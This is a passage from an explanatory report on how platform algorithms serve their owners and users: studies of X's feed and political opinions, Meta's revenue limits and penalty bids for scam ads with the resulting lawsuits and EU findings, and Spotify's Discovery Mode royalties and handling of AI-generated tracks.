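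Another, simpler explanation for the party gap could be that the feed favored the same values for everyone. It amplified posts expressing security, rule-following and tradition, and demoted posts expressing care for others and concern for nature. If Republicans in the sample cared more about tradition and Democrats more about nature, such a feed would fit Republicans better, regardless of how either group replied to posts. The likes, reposts and replies of X's users as a whole also matched Republicans' values more closely, so a Democrat's feed may partly reflect what other people engaged with.

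X did not answer a request for comment, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Nikita Bier responded publicly that the finding about replies was "no longer true" after the July change. Bier said the change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude but gave no data. In that response, Bier didn't dispute what happened in 2024, and Bier's admission that the reply predictor had fed ragebait supports part of the researchers' explanation.

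### Seven weeks on a different feed

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues measured how changing which feed people used affected their behaviour and opinions, whereas Milli and Epstein and their colleagues had recorded feeds without changing them. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to either the algorithmic For You feed or the chronological Following feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The polling company YouGov recruited the participants, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. About 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed most or all of the time.

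Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the default algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore switched the algorithm on for some people, switched it off for others, and left the rest on the feed they already used.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
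| Average share of top priorities that were Republican ones | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning on the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other party, or how satisfied they were with their lives. Opinions shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

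Only 1,206 people had started on the chronological feed, so the estimates are imprecise. For instance, the true effect on views of the Trump investigations could plausibly be from about 1 to 10 percentage points.

Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts in the algorithmic and chronological feeds of several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. The algorithm changed the sources of posts more. It cut the share from news outlets by more than half, from 26.7% to 11.3%, and raised the share from political activists from 21.5% to 27.3%. It also raised the share of entertainment posts from 42.4% to 51.6%. These changes may have suited advertisers and users looking for fun, at the expense of news publishers.

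These findings don't show that X set out to persuade anyone. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the political shift may be a by-product of ranking for attention on a platform where engaging political posts happened to be more conservative. Gauthier and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the platform. Even an unintended shift can suit a platform's owner, who then has little reason to correct it.

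### Why switching off changed so little

People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one kept roughly the same opinions. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. Because a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, those activists would still appear after the person switched back.

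In an invented example, a user follows 100 accounts that each post once a day. During seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, the user adds four activists who each post 15 times a day. After the user switches back to the chronological feed, those four accounts supply 60 of the day's 160 posts, so the algorithm still affects more than a third of what the user sees.

The researchers checked this by reconstructing the chronological feeds that participants would have seen at the end of the experiment. The reconstructed feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed chronological. The opinion results were also consistent with this. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on held views much like those of its long-standing users, and long-standing users who had switched it off had not changed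 their views.

However, nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The comparison is between different people, and those who had originally chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control, which may affect how people react to an algorithm.

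The asymmetry also weakens Milli and colleagues' comparison. They used the chronological feed as a baseline reflecting users' own choices, but Twitter's algorithm had already influenced whom those users followed. The baseline may therefore have contained some of the material the algorithm promotes.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Persistence would help to explain a puzzling earlier result. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation didn't detectably change.

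Another experiment during the same election, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the algorithm but cut what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They saw more from the other side and less uncivil language. None of eight preregistered measures of attitude changed, including dislike of the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims. The estimates were precise, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result.

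These results partly agree with those of the X experiment. Guess and colleagues switched an algorithm off, and switching it off on X didn't change opinions either. Dislike of the opposing party also didn't change on any of the platforms. The opinions that did change on X were about current issues, such as the investigations of Trump, and people may be easier to sway on those.

The platforms also differ in how much politics users see. About half of the posts recorded on X were political, compared with a small fraction of what Facebook users saw. Timing may matter too. People hear about politics from many sources in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, so a feed may be less likely to change their minds then than it could have been in the quieter summer of 2023. No experiment has separated these explanations by switching an algorithm on for new Facebook users, so the difference in results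 could still come from the platforms.

Studies in which people left Facebook fit the idea that followed accounts matter, because leaving removes those accounts' posts, whereas a chronological feed doesn't. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving reduced polarisation and a 2020 experiment in which it lowered reported net votes for Trump, although the effect on votes fell short of the researchers' own threshold.

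All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand or tens of thousands of people on platforms with many millions of users, so creators had no reason to post differently. If a ranking algorithm does most of its harm by encouraging publishers and politicians to be angrier, as Facebook's researchers heard from political parties in Europe, this kind of experiment will miss that harm whether it turns the algorithm on or off. Turning it off for one person doesn't undo its effect on what everyone else posts.

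### A conflict within the user?

Milli and colleagues' results, and especially Epstein and colleagues', could be read as evidence that X profits by giving people what they don't want. In Stanford's account of the study, Epstein instead says the tension is within users, who look for content that fits their values but react to content that offends them. On this view, the ranking serves one of two things that the same person wants.

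Philosophers describe such cases using second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. *Recommended Selves* (2026) gives the example of someone who "hate-watches" a video, watching it to despise it, and doesn't want to see more like it. If a platform records only what people watch, its data will look the same for this person as for someone who liked the video.

A reply can be even harder to interpret. Someone who cares deeply about nature may reply to a post mocking conservation because they hold that value. Epstein and colleagues' method would count the post as a poor match for the person's values, even though the reply expressed them well. The person might be glad they replied, sorry they had to, and unwilling to do it every day. These reactions are compatible, but a single prediction that the person will reply can't capture them.

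People's considered preferences can also conflict with one another. When Kim and colleagues asked participants to design an ideal news feed, they weighed trustworthiness against relevance and judged the balance of the whole feed rather than each post. Milli and colleagues found that users' stated preferences favoured more politically agreeable content, which suggests that people may favour their own political side even on reflection. They contrast this with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which found that ranking by stated preference showed people less content from their own racial or religious group.

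A gap between what users do and what they say they want doesn't by itself show that a platform is exploiting them, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a well-meaning platform implies. Sometimes the two measures are unrelated. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), when people ranked their feeds by values they had chosen, the resulting order had no correlation, positive or negative, with the engagement ranking.

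The evidence that people lose out by their own standards is stronger when they act to restrain themselves. *Recommended Selves* cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), who offered people limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. The economists found "clear evidence that people have self-control problems" and use more digital media than they would have chosen in advance. This is more persuasive than a survey answer because accepting a limit means giving up some freedom, and people who only wanted to sound virtuous could have declined it.

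Even when the conflict starts within the user, the platform still affects the outcome. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a person who tries to steer an engagement-maximising system by refusing some of what it offers. In one example, someone wants calm music while working. Suppose that a catchy song, once started, leads to ten minutes of listening on average and a calm one leads to four. If the person always accepts calm songs and accepts catchy ones with probability f, offering a catchy song yields 10f minutes of listening on average and offering a calm one yields 4. The system will switch to calm music only if f is below 0.4, so the person must refuse more than 60% of the catchy songs. The system would eventually respond to what the person wants, but the listener has to make all the effort, and the platform earns more each time they lapse.

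Turning on X's algorithm increased use of the platform but did not measurably change users' life satisfaction. In Milli and colleagues' data, users welcomed the tweets it chose about as much as the newest ones. The platform therefore gained, while its users gained almost nothing and lost little on these measures. The clearest drawback for users was in the political tweets, though most of their answers about those were still favourable.

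Some of that harm may not even benefit X. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which Piccardi and colleagues moved posts with strong hostility towards political opponents lower in people's feeds on X. Liking and sharing did not fall. Facebook saw a similar result when it stopped counting angry reactions. If a platform loses nothing by removing hostile posts, it has no reason to keep showing them, either because its users have conflicting desires or because their interests conflict with its owner's.

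## Meta's advertising system and fraudulent ads

Fraudulent ads are harder for a platform to give up than angry posts, because Meta earns money each time it shows an ad for a fake investment scheme, and its staff can estimate how much money it would lose by removing the advertiser. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal documents containing such estimates. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints that article and later ones that draw on internal Meta documents.

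### The figures in the documents

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 10.1% of 2024 revenue, about $16 billion | Meta's projection, late that year, of its income from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal gambling |
| 15 billion a day | Estimated number of times users saw "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud |
| $7 billion a year | Income from those higher-risk ads |
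| 95% | How certain of fraud Meta's automated systems had to be before it banned an advertiser |
| 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million | The most that the team vetting suspicious advertisers could cost Meta in the first half of 2025 |

People sometimes mix up these figures. Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026), a press release from a law firm helping a Californian county sue Meta, gives $7 billion as Meta's "violating revenue". In Horwitz's account, that term covers income from every ad that breaks Meta's rules, which matches the $16 billion figure, and the $7 billion is the part from the most obvious scams. The 15 billion figure counts the times ads were shown, not the number of separate ads. If the $7 billion and 15 billion estimates are both right, Meta earned about $1.28 for every thousand times it showed a higher-risk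 scam ad.

The 95% threshold means that an advertiser with a 90% chance of being a fraudster could keep advertising. If Meta's only options were to ban an advertiser or do nothing, this threshold would imply that wrongly banning one business is as bad as letting 19 fraudsters keep advertising. Small advertisers also had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked them, and some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

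### How the auction picks an ad

When someone opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta holds an instant auction for the ad slot. Power Digital, a marketing agency, gives the formula:

total value = (bid × estimated action rate) + relevance and quality

In Meta's ad auctions, the ad with the highest total value wins. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* lists three inputs to that value: the advertiser's bid, the ad's quality and the estimated action rate, which is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Jon Loomer (2025), who podcasts about advertising on Meta, points out that if the highest bid always won, rich advertisers with terrible ads would dominate and spoil the experience for users. But the formula adds quality instead of multiplying by it, so a high bid or a high predicted response can still outweigh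 poor quality.

Meta predicts the response partly from the kinds of content a person has engaged with before, according to Jon Loomer. In this invented example, a shoe shop and a fake investment scheme compete to reach the same person:

| Ad | Bid per click | Chance of a click | Quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | $1 | 2% | $0.005 | $0.025 |
| Fake investment, at first | $2 | 1% | $0.001 | $0.021 |
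| Fake investment, after the person clicks a similar ad | $2 | 1.5% | $0.001 | $0.031 |

The shoe ad wins at first. Then the person clicks a scam ad in another slot, their predicted response to similar ads rises by half, and the fake investment ad wins, although neither advertiser has changed its bid. Meta's staff had noted that users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them.

A click on a fraudulent ad is especially poor evidence of what someone wants. Unlike the guest in Kleinberg and colleagues' example, who at least knew that the bowl held potato chips, the person clicking has usually misunderstood what the ad offers.

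Meta's tools can also make an ad more enticing. In November 2025 Horwitz bought ads promising a weekly return of 10%, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's software suggested ten variants, including one with the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" It also offered to test them and spend more on whichever performed best. Horwitz declined, but the original ads reached more than 20,000 people and drew over three dozen inquiries.

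### A penalty compared with a ban

In 2024 Meta began charging suspected fraudsters more when it wasn't certain enough to ban them. Staff called these charges "penalty bids". Meta hasn't published the calculation, but a simplified auction shows how such a penalty can work.

Suppose a suspect advertiser bids $10 in each of four auctions, each for a thousand showings. All bids already account for quality and predicted response, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Under the penalty, Meta counts only half of the suspect's bid, so the suspect must pay $8 to beat an honest advertiser's $4 bid.

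| Top two honest bids | No penalty | Half the bid counts | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 and $3 | Suspect pays $4 | Suspect pays $8 | Honest ad pays $3 |
| $6 and $4 | Suspect pays $6 | Honest ad pays $5 | Honest ad pays $4 |
| $7 and $5 | Suspect pays $7 | Honest ad pays $5 | Honest ad pays $5 |
| $9 and $6 | Suspect pays $9 | Honest ad pays $6 | Honest ad pays $6 |
| **Meta's income** | **$26** | **$24** | **$18** |

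The penalty cuts the suspect's wins from four to one, but Meta earns twice as much from the remaining win as it would have without the penalty. Users see the suspect's ad 1,000 times instead of 4,000. Under a ban, they don't see it, and Meta loses $8 rather than the full $26 the suspect was paying, because honest advertisers buy the space. For the same reason, Meta would have lost less than $16 billion a year by removing every banned ad.

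Honest advertisers do best under the ban. In the second auction, an honest advertiser pays $5 under the penalty rather than $4 under the ban, because the suspect's bid sets the price even when halved. Santa Clara County similarly alleges in its lawsuit that scam ads drive up costs for legitimate small businesses.

A light penalty can make suspected fraud more profitable for the platform. If Meta counted 80% of the suspect's bid, the suspect would win three auctions, paying $5, $7.50 and $8.75, and an honest advertiser would pay $8 in the fourth. Meta would earn $29.25, more than with no penalty. Meta's actual penalty doesn't seem to have had this effect. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests after the launch found fewer reports of scams and slightly lower ad revenue overall.

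Charging an advertiser more makes sense when Meta is unsure whether it is fraudulent, since a ban could destroy an honest business. This defence is weaker for Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, because Meta had found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices when it raised the company's prices. Meta later cut ties with the company, but didn't tell Reuters when.

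### How much revenue enforcement could cost

The manager who oversaw the work on suspicious advertisers urged caution in February 2025, writing, "We have specific revenue guardrails." The team could lose Meta up to $135 million in revenue over six months, including revenue from honest ads blocked by mistake. Meta earned about $3.5 billion over six months from scam ads that staff said presented "higher legal risk", so the team could eliminate less than 4% of that revenue before reaching the limit.

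Fortune (2025) described the 0.15% as the maximum revenue Meta was willing to forgo. Stone said that it came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. Meta's targets partly support Stone's answer. After executives presented a plan to Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024, they aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, then to 6% in 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. The first cut, 2.8 percentage points, is nearly 19 times the 0.15%. Penalty bids and other teams' work could have contributed to it, and honest advertisers would have replaced some of the lost income, but Meta evidently expected a much larger change than this one team could make within the 0.15%.

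The documents about China are harder to reconcile with Meta's account. Chinese companies spent $18.4 billion on advertising with Meta in 2024, and staff calculated that about 19% of this went on ads for scams and other banned content. A special team reduced the share to 9% in the second half of the year. After an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", in the words of one document, managers asked the team to pause, and Meta disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Whatever Zuckerberg said, the share rose after Meta became less willing to enforce its rules.

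Checking every advertiser's identity would have been a broader remedy. Staff estimated that Meta could introduce the checks in any country within six weeks, but that doing so would cost about $2 billion and lose the company up to 4.8% of its revenue. Meta considered announcing such a policy in 2025 but decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

### Meta's reply

Stone told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later found that the true share was lower, but he declined to give the figure. He also said Meta had made the estimate to check its planned spending on fighting fraud, and had then gone ahead with that spending. He denied that Meta's policy was to act only when regulators forced it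 to, and said Meta had substantially expanded the staff who work on scam ads.

Meta argues that fraud is against its own interests because neither users nor legitimate advertisers want scam ads. By November 2025, it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising that year, and user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta now says it removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in a year.

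The number of removals can't be compared with the 15 billion daily showings, since Meta can show one ad thousands of times or remove it before anyone sees it. Removals also rise when fraudsters submit more ads. The drop in user reports is better evidence of progress, but people may stop reporting scams if Meta doesn't act on their reports. In 2023 safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters who had messaged users.

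### Taiwan, the courts and the European Union

Before the documents became public, Taiwan had already forced Meta to change by requiring platforms to verify all advertisers. Meta's staff understood that each unverified scam ad would bring a $180,000 fine. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profit in Taiwan, so Meta complied. The government reports that investment scam ads fell by 96%, although it had also introduced detection software and a reporting portal. In Meta's tests in places with such rules, verification alone immediately cut scam ads by up to 29%.

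Much of the blocked advertising moved elsewhere. If an advertiser has chosen several countries and can't reach users in one, Meta's system shows the ads more often in the others. Staff wrote that the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the same "would go for harm as well". Taiwan therefore protected its residents partly by shifting harm to people in other countries.

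Meta has won several early court rulings in the United States. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed a suit over fraudsters' property ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). Another judge dismissed two proposed class actions over investment scams that had cost people nearly $30 million. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* explains that the judge considered such state-law claims barred by federal securities law, a separate question from whether Meta had done enough to stop the ads.

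Meta also relies on Section 230, a US law that generally shields platforms from liability for what other people publish on them. It has invoked the law against a lawsuit over fake investment ads that showed real advisers' faces (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). The Consumer Federation of America, which is fighting Meta in a separate case, argues that the law doesn't give the company "sweeping immunity" (MediaPost, 2026, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*).

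Governments have also sued Meta. The US Virgin Islands did so in December 2025 and Santa Clara County in May 2026. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Rhode Island became the first state to sue, in October. In *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office alleges that Meta knowingly used personal data to help advertisers target the people most likely to respond to scams. An auction that rewards predicted clicks would direct scam ads to those people even if nobody at Meta intended it, so Meta's knowledge is likely to be an important point of dispute. Meta calls the suit unfounded.

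Some of the allegations go further than the published evidence. Quartz (2026) quotes Santa Clara County's claim that Meta can adjust the flow of scam ads to smooth its earnings. The county makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove.

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had failed to assess the risk of scam ads properly or take effective measures against them (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind its ads, for instance by verifying advertisers, and to make scams easier to report. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings and can still contest them.

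If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue of nearly $201 billion. Staff had expected penalties of up to $1 billion over scam ads. The higher-risk ads brought in $7 billion a year, far more than the expected penalties but less than the maximum European fine.

Meta has moved closer to the policy it once resisted. Meta (2026) announced in March that verified advertisers would supply 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. It expects the remaining 10% to come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop. At 2025 revenue, that 10% would be about $20 billion a year, so it matters a great deal how well Meta identifies low-risk businesses.

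### The price implied by a revenue limit

The $135 million limit directly shows how much income Meta will give up over six months to protect users, and anyone can compare it with what Meta earns from the ads in question. X's weight for a report is hard to interpret this way because it partly reflects how rare reports are.

Meta's limit restricted how much revenue the staff protecting users could give up, whereas a minimum predicted rating protects users. The limit would have been the same whether the remaining scams cost victims $200 million or $20 billion, so it shows the most that Meta planned to pay, but not how much it thought those losses mattered.

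Such a limit also makes the biggest fraudsters the hardest to remove, because removing each one uses up more of the allowance. In May 2025 staff found 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had brought in $28 million from banned ads in a month. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies that controlled them, a colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the total, after checking that colleagues working on ad growth wouldn't object.

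Taiwan's $180,000 fine put a very different price on the same harm. At $1.28 per thousand showings, Meta would have to show a scam ad to Taiwan's 23 million people about 140 million times in total to earn back the fine.

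## Spotify: listeners, artists and paid reach

Musicians on Spotify, the largest music streaming service, can improve their chances of being recommended by accepting a lower royalty, whereas advertisers on Facebook bid money for a place in the feed. Listeners want songs they will enjoy and artists want an audience and an income, while Spotify earns more when it pays less for the songs people play.

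### How a play turns into money

Spotify sets aside a share of its revenue for recordings and divides it among labels and distributors according to their share of all plays. The labels and distributors then pay the artists. The amount per play is therefore not fixed, but the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, cites a reported payout of $0.003 to $0.005 in *Does Spotify's New Discovery Mode Resemble Anti-Creator Payola*.

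Because artists share one royalty pool, extra plays for one artist reduce what the others receive. The rapper RBX sued Spotify in November 2025, alleging that bots had played Drake's songs billions of times at other artists' expense. According to Law360's *Spotify Beats Rapper's Bot-Streaming Royalty Suit For Good*, a judge has since permanently dismissed the case, finding that Spotify had no duty to protect artists from other people's misconduct.

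If the royalty pool is a fixed share of revenue, Spotify saves nothing by steering listeners from one ordinary song to another, but it saves money by steering them to tracks it licenses for less than the usual rate. Suppose a million plays cost $4,000, and 100,000 of them move to tracks that Spotify licenses at half price. Ordinary rights holders then receive $3,600, the owners of the cheaper tracks receive $200, and Spotify keeps $200. Burke and colleagues note that Spotify acknowledges, at the bottom of its page on recommendations, that commercial considerations may influence them, "such as the cost of content or whether we can monetize it".

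Spotify can also cut its costs without changing its rankings. Songwriters receive a separate royalty, and in the United States a government board sets the rate, which is lower when a service sells music in a bundle with other products. To get the lower rate, Spotify reclassified its US Premium subscription as a bundle in March 2024, on the grounds that it included audiobooks. Boles (2026), in *Spotify kept $592m via audiobook bundling, column says*, reports a trade columnist's estimate that the change saved the company about $592 million over roughly two and a half years.

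### Discovery Mode step by step

Recommendations matter to artists because they bring new listeners. Spotify's *Discovery Mode*, a page aimed at artists, says that people hear an artist for the first time 16 billion times a month, and that a third of all discoveries come from personalised recommendations. Discovery Mode, which Spotify launched in 2020, lets artists and labels influence some of those recommendations. It works as follows:

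1. The artist or label chooses songs to promote. According to Proton's *What is Spotify Discovery Mode*, a distributor's help page, the artist must have at least 25,000 monthly listeners and three eligible tracks.
2. Spotify adds a signal to its algorithms that makes those songs more likely to be recommended, without guaranteeing it.
3. The signal applies only in certain "contexts". Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts* lists Radio, Autoplay (which keeps music going when an album or playlist ends) and several kinds of personalised mix.
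4. Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties from every play of the chosen songs in those contexts, including plays they would have had anyway. Plays elsewhere earn the full royalty.
5. If many listeners skip a song, Spotify reduces the boost.

Personalised mixes carry the label "Made for" and the listener's username, but when some songs are boosted, the ranking doesn't serve the listener alone. Listeners can't tell from the general statement about commercial considerations which songs have a boost.

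### When an artist gains

An artist who keeps 70% of the royalty needs about 43% more plays (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43) to earn the same amount. The table shows an invented song with 100,000 monthly plays in the Discovery Mode contexts and 200,000 elsewhere, at $0.004 per play.

| Effect of Discovery Mode | Income from the contexts | Income from elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled | $400 | $800 | $1,200 |
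| 20% more plays in the contexts | $336 | $800 | $1,136 |
| 43% more | $400 | $800 | $1,200 |
| 60% more | $448 | $800 | $1,248 |
| 20% more, plus 20,000 extra plays elsewhere | $336 | $880 | $1,216 |

The last row shows why a modest boost can still pay. Someone who hears a song on Radio may save it and play it again later, and the artist earns the full royalty on those later plays. Spotify says that in the first month artists see average increases of 50% in saves, 44% in additions to users' playlists and 37% in follows. These figures come from statistical modelling. Spotify advises artists to use the tool when they tour or release an album, among other occasions, but it doesn't explain how it separates the effect of the boost from the effect of those events.

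In a letter to two members of Congress, Spotify (2021) said that artists in its pilot had gained over 40% more listeners on average. This figure counts listeners across the whole service, so it doesn't show whether plays in the contexts rose by the necessary 43%. However, Spotify also said that participating labels had earned more for their artists. Results varied widely between songs. One artist enrolled 33 tracks; 14 did very well and the rest had neutral or negative results, so her label withdrew the weaker ones.

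### When every artist joins

The pilot compared artists who had a boost with the many on the service who didn't. In a simple model, ten equally popular songs share a million monthly plays on Radio, and each play earns $0.004. Enrolling a song makes Radio 1.6 times as likely to choose it.

| Songs enrolled | Each enrolled song earns | Each other song earns | Spotify's commission |
|---|---|---|---|
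| None | – | $400 | $0 |
| One | $423 | $377 | $181 |
| Nine | $291 | $260 | $1,122 |
| All ten | $280 | – | $1,200 |

The first artist to enrol gains $23, and the other nine lose $23 each. An artist earns more by enrolling, no matter how many others already have. Once all ten have enrolled, the boosts cancel out, and each song gets the same 100,000 plays as before but earns 30% less. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no artist can do better by changing only their own behaviour, because one who left would earn $260 instead of $280.

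The members of Congress had raised the same worry, calling it a "race to the bottom". Spotify replied that open competition was healthier than the existing system, in which a few big names receive most of the labels' marketing money. That is a fair point about who can afford to compete, since an artist with no budget can use Discovery Mode and pays only when people play the song. But it doesn't resolve the worry, because a tool open to everyone can't give everyone a larger share of the same listening time.

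Two other points in Spotify's defence are reasons to expect less damage. The company said that algorithmic discovery produced only a small percentage of plays, so most royalties would be unaffected. Spotify also reduces the boost for songs that people skip, so the boosts wouldn't cancel exactly and songs that listeners liked would keep an advantage.

Spotify told Congress it wanted to make Discovery Mode accessible to every artist, but under the rules Proton lists, an artist with 10,000 monthly listeners can't join. Songs outside the scheme lose plays as others enrol, so Discovery Mode may help artists with a moderate following at the expense of those with hardly any.

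### Payola, a lawsuit and a Texas inquiry

Critics compare Discovery Mode with payola, the long-banned practice of bribing DJs and radio stations to play records. In both cases, a payment can affect what people hear without their knowing it, but payola bought airtime with cash, whereas an artist in Discovery Mode gives up part of a royalty for a better chance of a play. US radio stations must disclose paid plays. *Payola Controlla*, a New York University law journal article, explains that streaming services need to disclose only active endorsements, so most paid placements stay hidden.

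Genevieve Capolongo, a Spotify subscriber, sued on these grounds in November 2025. In her complaint, *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025), she accuses the company of selling recommendations "to the highest bidder" and asks the court to make it disclose when commercial incentives drive placement. Spotify called the allegations "nonsense" (Music Business Worldwide, *Spotify calls 'payola' lawsuit 'nonsense' as class action targets playlist practices*) and pointed out that Discovery Mode doesn't operate in Discover Weekly or the AI DJ, two of the features she had named. "Highest bidder" also describes Discovery Mode poorly because, according to Proton, participants give up the same 30%.

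No court has ruled on whether Discovery Mode misleads listeners. On 30 April 2026 a federal judge dismissed the class claims and sent Capolongo to individual arbitration, because she had accepted Spotify's terms of use. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit*, she had sought roughly $5 to $21, which is hardly worth pursuing alone. In *Did Spotify Mislead You About Personalized Music Recommendations* (2026), the law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow invited other users to sign up for possible claims of $500 or more. It has since closed the offer to new clients.

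State officials can avoid the arbitration problem. On 22 April 2026 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation into Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music over alleged undisclosed payments for promotion. Mondaq's *Texas Attorney General Targets Music Streaming Payola* notes that authorities may not need to prove that a service intended to deceive or that consumers relied on its statements.

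### Commissioned tracks and AI-made music

Discovery Mode makes some plays of existing songs cheaper for Spotify. In December 2024, the journalist Liz Pelly reported in Harper's Magazine that Spotify also got background music on cheaper terms from production companies, often under invented artist names, and that its staff worked to place this music on playlists for activities such as sleeping and concentrating. A listener who wants something unobtrusive to work to may be just as happy with such a track, but the musician who would otherwise have had its place on the playlist loses out.

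In September 2025 Sam Duboff, Spotify's head of music marketing, denied a related rumour that the company was adding AI-generated songs to playlists to avoid paying artists. *Spotify is finally taking steps to address its AI slop* quotes him calling this "categorically and absolutely false" and saying that Spotify creates no music, with or without AI. His denial doesn't contradict Pelly's report, which was about music made by other companies.

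AI has since made it much easier to fill a streaming service with music. In June 2025 an AI group called The Velvet Sundown went viral, and its most popular song passed three million plays, according to The Local's *Sweden's Spotify introduces transparency measures to tackle AI abuse* (2025). At $0.004 per play, that song would have earned about $12,000. By April 2026 AI-made tracks accounted for 44% of the music uploaded each day to Deezer, a rival service, according to The Star's *Spotify rolls out badge to distinguish human artists from AI* (2026). Uploads are a poor measure, however, of how much people listen to these tracks.

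Some uploaders want royalties more than an audience. A play earns a royalty after 30 seconds, so spammers upload tracks just longer than that. Five 31-second tracks take less time to play than a typical song but earn five royalties instead of one. In September 2025 Spotify announced a filter that stops recommending tracks from uploaders who use such tactics, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*.

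In August 2026, Spotify said it would label "AI Personas", profiles that present an AI-generated identity as an artist, and leave them out of editorial and algorithmic recommendations by default. Listeners who follow such a profile can still receive its music. The label covers only the artist's identity, so a real person can release AI-made songs without it.

McNeal (2026) reports in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* that by October 2026 Spotify had taken more than 50 million AI slop and spam tracks out of its recommendations. But Holt (2026) cautions in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* that the company hasn't necessarily removed them from the service. A track that Spotify never recommends can still draw on the royalty pool if people or bots find it another way.

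This policy suits human artists and probably most listeners, and it costs Spotify little. As long as AI-made tracks earn the normal royalty, Spotify saves nothing by playing them. Its incentives would change if someone offered it AI-made music at a discount.

### What Spotify's scientists measured

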